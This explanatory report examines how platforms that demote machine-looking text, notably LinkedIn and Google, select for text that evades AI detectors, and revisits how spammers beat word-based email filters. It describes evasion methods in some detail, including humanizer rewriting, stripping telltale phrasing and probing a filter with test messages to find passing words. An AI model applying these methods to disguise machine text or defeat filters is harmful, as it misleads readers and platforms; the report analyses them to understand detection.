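# How ranking penalties on detectable AI text select for text that evades detection

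## What does it mean for a ranking to select for text that hides its machine origin?

Social networks and search engines hold more text than anyone could read, so they rank it, and the ranking largely determines how many people see each item. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, have made fluent text very easy to produce, and much of it goes to people who cannot keep up. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were machine-written. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* describes the same problem in newspapers, courts and academic journals, and an arms race between the people who send such text and the people who try to sort it.

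Some platforms now show a post to fewer people when it looks machine-written. This gives people less reason to post text that is recognizably machine-written, but it does not affect machine-written text that passes for human. Among machine-written posts, those that pass for human therefore tend to become more common. This tendency is a selection pressure, whether or not anyone intends it.

### From a score to a flag

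A detector scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text whose score falls on the machine side of it. Thresholds differ a good deal between tools. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tests seven detectors. It counts a text as machine-written if the text scores below 0.85 on Binoculars, an open-source detector on which low scores point to a machine. For commercial tools such as Pangram and GPTZero, the threshold is a reported AI share above 0.5.

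Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it misses. Requiring a more extreme score before flagging a text reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, show how large the trade-off can be between catching machine text and wrongly flagging human text. They had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained one detector per version, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of human abstracts. Flagging an abstract if any of the 23 detectors flagged it caught nearly every rewrite, but also flagged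 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts, but missed 33.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest in the set.

They also tested Pangram, which some conferences and journals use. It wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, so a detector's false negative rate means little unless the model that wrote the text is named. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) points out that false positive rates also vary, depending on the kind of human text tested.

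False positives are also easier to count than false negatives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured two detectors' false positives on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT came out. It could not estimate false negatives, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. Similarly, a platform can run its detector on posts from before ChatGPT and count the false positives, but it has no comparable way to count the disguised AI posts that the detector misses, which the penalty makes more common.

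### Demotion is not removal

Demotion means showing an item to fewer people without removing it. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, calls this "reduction". Anyone who looks for a demoted video can still find it, but the platform stops recommending it or ranks it lower in the feed. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would demote videos that came close to breaking its rules.

A platform can use the same score to decide whether to hide a comment or delete it. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes a Facebook classifier for comments that incite violence. If a comment scored above one threshold, Facebook hid it by default. If it scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and sent the author a warning.

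Feedback is any sign that tells an author whether the classifier flagged an item, such as a warning. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) note in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* that demotion typically comes without notice to the author or viewer. The author sees only a view count, which also varies with the topic, the time of day and luck. It is therefore hard for any one person to work out what the detector flags, but a difference in reach can still add up across thousands of authors.

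### What the platform wants and what it can measure

A platform that demotes machine-looking posts may be targeting machine origin, which is a fact about how a text was produced, or low quality, which is a judgement about its worth to readers. In either case, it acts on a high detector score. LinkedIn seems to be targeting low quality. It often keeps posts it regards as "AI slop" from spreading beyond the poster's direct contacts, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, but it also says that using AI to help write is fine, according to PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote*.

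Whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text is useful. An engineer with shaky English may have a model polish a useful post, while someone else may type out platitudes by hand. Machine origin is also not one clear category. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that the right label for a text depends on whether one wants to catch any AI involvement or only text written mostly by a machine, and that developers should build detectors for particular uses.

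The platform directly measures only the score, which is a proxy for what it cares about. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) gives a simple model of this gap. A text is a point with *D* coordinates, *z*₁ to *z*_D. The detector flags the text when *z*₁ exceeds a threshold ν, but quality depends on all *D* coordinates. An author can therefore escape the flag by lowering only *z*₁. If *z*₁ is the frequency of words like "delve", the author can use those words less often and leave the rest of the post unchanged.

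Goodhart's law is the general statement of this problem. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that patterns in statistics tend to break down when someone starts using them to steer behaviour. The more familiar wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), drawing on work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind the law, and each has a counterpart here:

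- *Regressional*: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly from the start. Some good posts score high and some bad ones score low before anyone reacts to the penalty.
- *Extremal*: hard optimisation pushes into territory where the old correlation no longer holds, such as text unlike anything in the detector's training data.
- *Causal*: changing the proxy does not change the goal. Deleting telltale words does not make a human the author, or the post any more worth reading.
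- *Adversarial*: people with aims of their own exploit the proxy.

Better statistics can partly fix the regressional problem, since the platform can estimate how often the score is misleading and discount it accordingly. The causal and adversarial problems are harder to fix because they arise from how people respond to the penalty.

### Deliberate evasion

The most obvious way a penalty leads to disguised text is deliberate evasion, which means changing an item so that a classifier passes it while its purpose stays the same. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe authors cutting the words and punctuation that readers associate with machines, or prompting the model to avoid them. Where polished text would look suspicious, authors can use a tool that inserts typos. Other tools, known as humanizers, rewrite machine text so that detectors pass it, and researchers have experimented with optimising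 text directly against a detector's score.

This route needs feedback, which an author can get from a commercial detector instead of the platform. The author runs drafts through the detector and keeps the one that passes. How well this works depends on how closely the commercial detector resembles the platform's, which the author usually can't know.

### Model makers change the default

Authors can also end up with disguised text without trying, because the company behind their model has changed how the model writes. Companies make such changes when users complain, and the changes may have nothing to do with detectors. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 less formal after users said it felt too cold. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made it "more natural in everyday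 conversations", with fewer bullet-heavy answers.

The em dash is the best-known case. It was already infamous as a sign of AI text by the time OpenAI got ChatGPT to obey users who told it to avoid the mark, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT's 'em dash' problem*. OpenAI didn't change the default, but Anthropic's newer models rarely use the dash even when users don't ask them to avoid it. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which also found that the model's overall word choice had moved closer to human writing. The model scored 0.052 on a measure of divergence from human articles, compared with 0.064 for its predecessor. However, 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns still appeared at least twice as often in its writing as in comparable human articles.

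This drift is not uniform. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) finds that the word choice of OpenAI's GPT models is becoming less human. A model can also use far fewer em dashes without sounding more natural. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 went from 6.4 em dashes per answer to about one in every twenty answers, yet had only an estimated 25% chance, based on testers' figures, of sounding more natural than the previous version. Anthropic has not said what caused the drop, so user complaints are only a plausible explanation.

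Removing dashes probably fools readers more than it fools detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno converted dashes and curly quotation marks to plain forms before training their detectors, and a detector trained on a model's rewrites still caught a median of 99.9% of them. Broad changes in vocabulary matter much more. Detectors trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, one of the two models whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. Meta may not have been trying to evade detectors, but anyone who switched to the new model got text that was harder to detect, at least until detectors were updated.

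### Copying what gets reach

Selection can work even if nobody is trying to evade detection and no language model changes. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) make this argument about research methods in *The natural selection of bad science*. Natural selection needs variation that affects survival or reproduction and can be passed on. Laboratories differ in their methods, some methods yield more publications, and students and rivals copy the laboratories that publish most. In their model, methods get worse even though every scientist is honest.

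Posts meet the same conditions. They vary in how machine-like they look, demotion gives the more machine-like ones less reach, and people pick up prompts, templates and habits of style from posts that did well.

An invented example shows how fast this could go. Suppose that 20% of machine-written posts are disguised and 80% are plain, meaning that they look machine-written. The penalty leaves plain posts with 0.6 of the reach that disguised ones get. In each round, authors copy styles in proportion to the reach each style had in total. If *p* is the disguised share, the next round's share is

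*p* / (*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*)).

The odds that a post is disguised start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each round multiplies them by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The disguised share rises from 20% to 29% after one round, then to 41%, 54%, 66% and 76% over the next four. This happens even if no author knows the detector exists.

The growth of the disguised share depends on the gap in reach. If the detector also caught some of the disguised posts, so that disguised posts averaged 0.8 of full reach, the odds would grow by a factor of only 0.8/0.6 each round, and the disguised share would be 51% after five rounds. Growth would also be slower if fewer authors copied the more successful style. The share would reach 48% after five rounds if half the authors, picked at random each round, kept their current style.

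The example leaves out human-written posts, and including them makes the penalty look better. Suppose a feed starts with 50 human posts, 10 disguised machine posts and 40 plain ones, there are no false positives, and authors can copy any of the three styles. After five rounds, human posts make up 79% of the feed, disguised ones 16% and plain ones 5%. Machine-written posts have fallen from half the feed to about a fifth, though three-quarters of those that remain are disguised. But this assumes that people who post machine text will go back to writing by hand if handwritten posts do well, and so give up the time the machine was saving them. Those who keep using the machine can avoid the penalty only by copying the disguised style.

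Whether real authors respond to silent demotion is less certain than the arithmetic. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a dataset of 412 million Facebook comments to compare users whose comments fell just above and just below the thresholds for hiding and deletion. Deletion, which came with a warning, reduced later rule-breaking, while hiding had small and statistically insignificant effects. Grüning and Katsaros report a trial with 100,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, half of whom had offensive posts filtered out of their feeds. Those users' views of such posts fell by 95%, but their own posting, including of offensive posts, did not change. Because the trial randomised viewers, it tests whether people imitate offensive posts less when they see fewer of them, not how authors respond when their own posts are demoted.

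Both results are evidence against quick copying, and the weakest part of the example is its assumption that authors copy strictly in proportion to reach. But both results concern offensive speech, and people mostly don't compare view counts before writing it. The author in the example is much more like a marketer who has ten post templates and drops the three that got the fewest views last month.

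## Which platforms now demote text that looks machine-written?

LinkedIn has the most explicit penalty on text that reads as if a machine wrote it. Google Search's rule against mass-produced pages catches a lot of machine-written text, but it applies to human-written pages too. Snapchat and Instagram also demote some AI-generated material, though their rules concern videos and accounts more than text.

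### LinkedIn's penalty

In May 2026 Laura Lorenzetti, a vice president at LinkedIn, announced that the network would stop recommending generic posts, including engagement bait, recycled "thought leadership" and text with obvious signs of AI writing, such as "it's not X, it's Y". The author's followers and direct connections can still see a flagged post, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*.

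According to Entrepreneur, LinkedIn trained its classifier on thousands of posts that editors and content managers had labelled as generic or original, usually with several people reviewing each post. The classifier therefore learns how editors judge a post, and nobody has to know how the author wrote it. For comments, LinkedIn also looks at how fast and how often an account posts. People who use automated tools may comment far more than anyone could by hand, and rewording the comments doesn't hide that pattern.

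A classifier trained this way can flag people who write every word themselves. In CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026), LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, Dan Roth, described a typical offender as someone who had followed the advice of LinkedIn coaches and written a post with a hook at the top and a "perfectly bulleted list". Someone could easily follow that advice without a chatbot.

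### How many flagged posts are innocent?

LinkedIn said that in early tests its system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time. The Next Web points out that the company shared no data on false positives, so nobody outside LinkedIn can work out how many of the flagged posts were generic.

Suppose that 10% of posts are slop, and that the classifier catches 94% of them and wrongly flags 6% of all other posts. The 94% figure comes from LinkedIn, and the other two are assumptions. Out of 1,000 posts, the classifier would flag 94 of the 100 that are slop and 54 of the 900 that are not. About 36% of the 148 flagged posts would therefore not be slop.

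More generally, if *b* is the share of posts that are slop, *d* the share of slop that the classifier catches and *f* the false positive rate, the innocent share of flagged posts is

*f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*).

The result depends heavily on the two assumed numbers. The innocent share falls to about 9% if the false positive rate is 1% instead of 6%, or if the rate stays at 6% but 40% of posts are slop.

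The 94% could be the share of slop caught, or it could be the share of flagged posts that editors agreed were generic. If it is the second, only 6% of the flagged posts in the test were wrongly flagged, and the amount of slop that got through is unknown.

Nakajima and Mizuno measured a very low false positive rate for Pangram on abstracts that were known to be human-written. That rate is not much of a guide here, because reasonable editors will sometimes disagree about whether a post is generic.

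### The slop button and the 40% figure

On 30 July LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. Hari Srinivasan, the chief product officer, said members' reports would help LinkedIn tune its models, because slop is hard to define and its definition changes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). LinkedIn also replaced its "enhance your post" tool with one that proofreads a post without changing the author's voice.

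Members used LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button more than a million times in about two weeks. In August, Srinivasan reported that views of what LinkedIn classifies as AI slop had fallen by 40% from a few weeks earlier (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*).

This figure covers only posts that LinkedIn classifies as slop, and TechSpot notes that LinkedIn hasn't said whether people are publishing less AI-generated content. Views of flagged posts can fall because LinkedIn shows each post to fewer people, because users post less slop, or because they reword their slop until the classifier no longer flags it. If flagged posts got 1,000 views a day and the users responsible for 400 of those views started using a humanizer that works, LinkedIn would record a 40% fall even though its members were reading as much machine-written text as before.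 Demotion is a much more likely explanation for a change over a few weeks, but the 40% figure alone can't rule out the other two.

LinkedIn also updated its classifiers over the same period. Unless it applied the new version to the earlier posts, the two totals come from different classifiers. The true fall was larger than 40% if the new version flags more posts, and smaller if it flags fewer. CNN credits the fall to better detection, while TechSpot reports that Srinivasan credited both members' reports and changes to detection. He compared two dates rather than two groups of members, so his figure can't separate the button's effect from that of the detection changes.

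If the whole fall came from lower reach per post, a slop post in August got 0.6 times as many views as it would have got a few weeks earlier. The invented copying example in the previous section happens to use the same ratio. The full gap between flagged and unflagged posts would be larger, because LinkedIn had already begun demoting slop before the earlier date.

LinkedIn has since extended the penalty to more comments. *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that comments LinkedIn suspects are AI-written now count as less valuable under the default "most relevant" order, and that users should get notifications only about high-quality comments on their posts. Srinivasan said views of slop comments fell by more than 20% in testing.

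### How much machine-written text is on LinkedIn?

The best outside figures come from companies that sell AI detection. In December, *Scrolling through ghosts* (GPTZero, 2026) reported on 43 million distinct posts that users of the company's browser extension scanned between February and October. From July to October, GPTZero flagged 18% of the posts on five social networks. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube.

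GPTZero has a commercial interest in these numbers being high, and people who install an AI detector may have unusual feeds. Its rival Pangram got a similar result for LinkedIn in July, when it flagged more than 40% of long posts. Spero (2026) explains in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* that Pangram's data also came from users of its browser extension, specifically those who had agreed to share their scans. The similar results make it less likely that a quirk of one detector produced the LinkedIn figure, but they do less to address the concern that people who install these extensions have unusual feeds.

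The trend over time is more relevant to LinkedIn's penalty. The share of LinkedIn posts that GPTZero flagged as AI-generated rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July and then stayed near that level, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). The trend across all networks is less clear. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports a rise from about 10% in February to 19% in July, but the data cover three networks in February and five in July. The two added networks include Facebook, which has a high share, so adding them may explain some of the rise.

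GPTZero's flat 42% and LinkedIn's 40% fall in views can both be accurate because they measure different things. GPTZero looks for machine-written posts, while LinkedIn measures views of slop, which doesn't include every machine-written post. GPTZero also counts each distinct post once, however many people see it, so a post that loses half its audience can still count in full.

Still, GPTZero's data includes only posts that appear in some user's feed, and a demoted post appears in fewer feeds. If LinkedIn were heavily demoting most machine-written posts, the share GPTZero detected should have dropped somewhat, unless people were also publishing more of them. The share did stop rising at about the time LinkedIn added its button. The penalty could have caused this, or most people who wanted to post with AI may already have been doing so. More machine-written posts could also have been getting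 past GPTZero's detector.

Some readers now use detection tools to decide what to read. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester who uses one on LinkedIn, told Bloomberg that he doesn't open the posts it flags. Rogelberg reports that in July Substack announced a partnership with Pangram that lets readers scan posts and comments for AI text. An author whose text looks machine-written can lose readers even if the platform doesn't demote it.

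### Google targets mass production

Since early 2023, Google's stated policy has allowed appropriate use of AI but treated using it mainly to manipulate search rankings as spam (Sullivan and Nelson, 2023).

In March 2024 Google replaced its rule on automatically generated content with one on "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The rule applies whether software, people or both produced the pages (Google, *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). Google therefore doesn't have to establish whether a person or software wrote a page before acting against it.

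Google's current spam policy keeps this definition. Its first example is using generative AI to make many pages without adding value for users, but the others include copying search results, stitching together other people's pages, and spreading content over several sites to hide how much of it there is.

Google also gives guidelines to the people it employs to rate search results. It recommends that website owners who use generative AI read the sections on scaled content abuse and on pages whose main content shows little to no effort, originality or added value. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* reports that one update brought the number of references to generative AI in the guidelines to 14, most of them warnings about scaled content abuse or paraphrasing.

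A stated policy doesn't reveal which features of a page the ranking software uses, and some of those features could be more common in machine-written text. The search consultant Mark Williams-Cook ran an informal test, which he describes in Search Engine Land's *Google's shifting approach to AI content*. He bought a new domain, had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer common questions about each of 10,000 video games, and published the unedited answers as 10,000 pages. At its peak the site got more than 100 clicks a day from Google. After about four months it lost a quarter of its traffic, and a month later Google stopped sending visitors, though Microsoft's Bing continued to.

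The test shows that Google can cut off a site of this kind completely, but not why it did. The pages were both machine-written and mass-produced, so Google may have reacted to either trait. A better test would have compared them with a few careful machine-written pages and with thousands of careless human-written ones.

### Snapchat and Instagram

Snapchat announced on 31 July that it would no longer recommend fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of videos from across the app. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that videos people edit or enhance with Snapchat's own AI tools are exempt but will carry a label. A month later, Instagram said it would demote accounts of AI-generated influencers that lack a clear label. Bell (2026) reports in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* that the rule does not cover other kinds of AI slop.

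Many other platforms have chosen measures other than demotion. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists measures including a Pinterest setting that lets users see less AI content, limits on what YouTube creators can earn from AI-generated copies of other people's work, and more labelling on TikTok.

### How the penalties on text compare

| Penalty | Target | Size | Feedback to authors |
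|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, posts | Generic text, including telltale AI phrasings | Often no reach beyond connections and followers | View counts, and a notice if members report the post as slop |
| Google, automated | Mass-produced pages that don't help users | Lower rank or no place in results | Search traffic |
| Google, after human review | The same | The same | A notice, and a chance to ask for a review |

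What an evader has to hide depends on what the platform's rule targets. On LinkedIn, cutting the phrases the company has named helps only as far as the classifier relies on phrasing. On Google, a publisher with 10,000 empty pages gains less from improving their style, because the rule concerns the number and usefulness of the pages. Spreading the pages over many sites to hide their number would help more, but Google's policy already lists that tactic. On Instagram, unusually, an account can avoid the penalty by disclosing its use of AI.

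LinkedIn's penalty affects authors with small followings more. A consultant with 50,000 followers can still reach many of them with a flagged post, while a newcomer with 80 connections depends on recommendations to reach almost anyone. The newcomer therefore has more to gain from passing the classifier. Google can take away all of a site's search traffic, and a site that depends on search would then lose nearly all of its readers.

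Feedback helps writers learn what a classifier will pass. When a human reviewer has acted against a site, Google sends the owner a notice through Search Console, its service for website owners. The owner can then apply for a review, according to Google (2024). Williams-Cook got no such notice when his traffic disappeared, which is one reason he thinks the cause was automated.

People who posted on LinkedIn used to get little feedback beyond their view counts. Since August, LinkedIn has been introducing a notice in a post's analytics when members have reported the post as seeming like AI slop, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working*. The notice reflects readers' reports rather than the classifier's decision, but the two should be related because LinkedIn uses the reports to tune its models. The company says it has safeguards to stop members from using reports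 to target one another unfairly.

Some authors also get advice from LinkedIn staff. Roth told CNN that people ask his colleagues why a post they ran through Claude or Gemini did badly, and the staff respond by asking whether they enjoyed reading it themselves. That question may lead some authors to write better posts, but those who only want their views back can ask the chatbot to make the text sound less machine-written.

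## How did spammers get past filters that learned from words?

Email went through a similar contest in the early 2000s. The first spam filters used handwritten rules, such as blocking any message that began "Dear Friend". The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing them and found that stricter rules also blocked more legitimate mail. In *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), he proposed a filter that learned from each user's own mail instead. His version missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. By the end of that year, more than 30 similar filters were available, and spammers had begun to adapt.

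### How the filter scores a message

The program starts with two piles of messages, one spam and one legitimate. Graham had about 4,000 in each. For every word, it calculates how common the word is in each pile. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, gives the example of "cash" appearing in 200 of 1,000 spam messages (20%) and 3 of 500 legitimate ones (0.6%), which makes it about 33 times as common in spam.

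A naive Bayes filter starts with the odds that any given message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word in the message. It is "naive" because it treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, although in real mail words like "mortgage" and "lenders" tend to turn up together. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score as a sum:

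score = log [*P*(spam) / *P*(legit)] + Σ log [*P*(*w*ᵢ | spam) / *P*(*w*ᵢ | legit)]

Here *P*(*w*ᵢ | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word *w*ᵢ. The filter blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. Words more common in spam raise the score, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it.

The message "Click for cash" scores 3.3, using base-10 logarithms, if half of all mail is spam and "for" is equally common in spam and legitimate mail. Under those assumptions, the first term is zero and "for" adds nothing. "Cash" adds 1.5. "Click" appeared in about 80% of Graham's spam and 1.2% of his legitimate mail, so it adds 1.8. A score of 3.3 means odds of about 2,200 to 1 that the message is spam. Graham blocked anything with a spam probability above 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 and a score of about 1.0.

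Now the spammer adds a word that is 20 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The score drops from 3.3 to 2.0, and the filter still blocks the message. A second, equally strong word lowers the score to 0.7, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. This is a good word attack, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to get spam past a filter. A word's position doesn't affect the score, so the spammer can put the good words at the bottom of the message, or in white text on a white background where the reader won't see them.

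### Disguised words were easier to catch

Many spammers began by hiding the words that filters had learned to associate with spam. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote an open-source filter called POPFile, collected their tricks from real messages. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) lists spaced-out words ("M O R T G A G E"), numbers in place of letters ("V1DE0 T4PE") and words broken up by HTML comments, which email programs don't display.

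These tricks mostly backfired. Graham (2003) reports in *So Far, So Good* that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998, or odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1. Graham got a lot of legitimate mail about spam, some of which mentioned Viagra, so the gap would be smaller for most people. Still, the many people with an innocent reason to mention Viagra would almost never spell it "V1agra". A new misspelling works only until the filter has seen it a few times, so each spammer has to be among the first to use it.

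Other spammers put the whole pitch in an image, which left the filter no words to check. But displaying an image from a website required HTML tags and a web address, both strong signs of spam. Image attachments never became common either. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) analysed a 15-year archive of 5.1 million messages and found image attachments in less than 5% of spam throughout the period.

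Spammers also added innocent text to their messages. One message in Graham-Cumming's collection contained a long news passage about weapons inspectors in Iraq, hidden inside a fake HTML tag. Graham found that pasted news and book passages had little effect on his filter. The passages didn't look like spam, but they didn't look much like his own mail either.

Graham's filter missed about 0.3% of spam, mostly messages with a link and a line or two of bland text, such as "Hey there. Check out the following". The spammers had moved the pitch to a website, where the filter couldn't read it. Graham counted this as progress, because every extra click loses some customers. The filter was selecting for short, bland messages that probably sold less.

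Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, analysed 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004 and found that 80% still used some form of trickery. But the share without tricks was growing, and he thought some spammers had realised the tricks made their messages easier to spot.

### Why random words looked like spam

Spammers could easily pad a message with random dictionary words, but in 2003 Graham considered this close to useless. His filter scored a message using only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from neutral, so adding neutral words could not outweigh a word like "viagra".

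Lowd and Meek found that adding random words to spam tended to make it look more like spam to the filters. They averaged the weights of about 23,000 dictionary words in two filters trained on 2004 mail, and in both the average word counted towards classifying a message as spam. Adding 132 random words to a typical blocked message would have roughly doubled the distance between its score and the naive Bayes filter's threshold.

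They explain, crediting Graham-Cumming, that most email was spam by then and many spammers were already padding it with random words. One message in his 2003 collection contained "aristocratical" and "meningorachidian". Few people use such words in letters to friends, so they would appear mainly in padding. The trick had become a sign of spam because so many spammers used it. If a popular humanizer makes the same few changes to every text, those changes could likewise become a sign of AI text.

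### How many good words does it take?

Spammers do much better if they choose the words carefully. To measure how much better, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold, but training sets the maximum entropy filter's weights jointly, to predict the labels as well as possible. They tested the filters on 10,000 later messages to different users.

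They set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%. That is high for email, though some of the apparent errors came from volunteers mislabelling messages. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were even easier to beat. They then estimated how many words they would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

A spammer who gets no feedback from a filter has to guess which words to add to a message. The most common English words worked poorly, and it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get past the filters. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer can find these by comparing public text with a collection of spam. The best list against a naive Bayes filter came from Reuters news articles, and it took 112 words. The best list against a maximum entropy filter came from posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and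 it took 149.

Those two figures make the attack look easier than it was. It needed 735 words from the Reuters list against maximum entropy and 257 from the Usenet list against naive Bayes. Without feedback, a spammer could not have known which list to use.

A spammer with an account on the target service can send test messages to that account and see which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one message that passes and one that the filter blocks. The spammer changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word, and the filter's threshold lies between them. The spammer then adds each dictionary word separately to the blocked version, and any word that gets it through is a good word.

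A longer search finds the strongest good words. The spammer adds a spammy word to the barely blocked message and tries the good words again. Only those that outweigh the spammy word can still get the message through. Repeating the test with other spammy words narrows the list further.

| Method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best list without feedback | 112 | 149 | None |
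| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

An attack that takes over 60,000 test messages can still be practical. Lowd and Meek point out that even 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, though 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, proves a related result for filters that add up word weights. A spammer who learns only whether each test passes can find a version of a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, and the number of tests grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

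The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but spammers who could see which messages got through could beat it more easily because it relied heavily on a few words. Its strongest good word moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for the strongest one in naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights, which forced the spammer to add 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. A detector's error rates on ordinary text are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work once authors start testing against it.

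### Retraining worked, at least for one round

Retraining filters on recent examples was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. They split their test messages in half. In the first half, they added good words to each spam message until it passed the filter, or gave up after 100 words. They then retrained the filters on the resulting messages, giving them extra weight, and tried the same attack on the second half.

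Before retraining, the attacks made the naive Bayes filter block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the word list, and the maximum entropy filter block over 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much of the attacked spam as they had blocked before any attack, with a loss of at most 0.15%.

However, the attack on the retrained filters drew on the same word lists as before, whereas a real spammer could have tested the new filters and found new words. Lowd and Meek call the experiment preliminary and say they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

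Later work supports the one-round result. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, describe a 2005 study in which Webb and colleagues tested four filters on about a million messages. Mixing passages of legitimate mail into spam cut the filters' accuracy from as high as 98% to between 50% and 75%, and training on such mixtures restored some of it. To make padding less useful, Jorgensen and colleagues propose a filter that splits each message into parts and blocks it if any part looks like spam. The simplest version cuts the message in half. A spammer could get around this by scattering good words throughout the text, so the researchers also tried splits that ignore word position.

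Misspellings can work again when a filter hasn't learned them. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes DeepWordBug, an algorithm that makes small changes to the characters in a text. The algorithm cut deep learning classifiers' accuracy on a standard set of emails from 99% to 40%. Graham's filter soon learned the new misspellings because users kept marking them as spam.

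Real spam also gives some idea of how fast filters go out of date. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues tested only the written rules for message content from six releases of SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Each release's new rules matched less spam after it came out, except those in the newest release, which spammers had had little time to react to. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

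Calais Guerra and colleagues take this as a sign that spammers noticed the new rules and changed their methods. That is plausible, but the timing doesn't always fit. In their own example, the use of HTML to disguise words began to decline at the end of 2003, but the SpamAssassin rules against it came out in June 2004. Something else must have started the decline, perhaps the filters that learned from users' mail. Some tricks also survived detection, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which became more common in spam in the years after SpamAssassin began to look for them.

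### Could a spammer know your words?

In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham argued that good word attacks would fail against a personal filter. The words that count most strongly as innocent are the names of a person's friends and the terms the person uses at work, and spammers "have no way of figuring out what they are". His own mail was full of "Lisp", the name of a programming language, and the word worked almost like a password.

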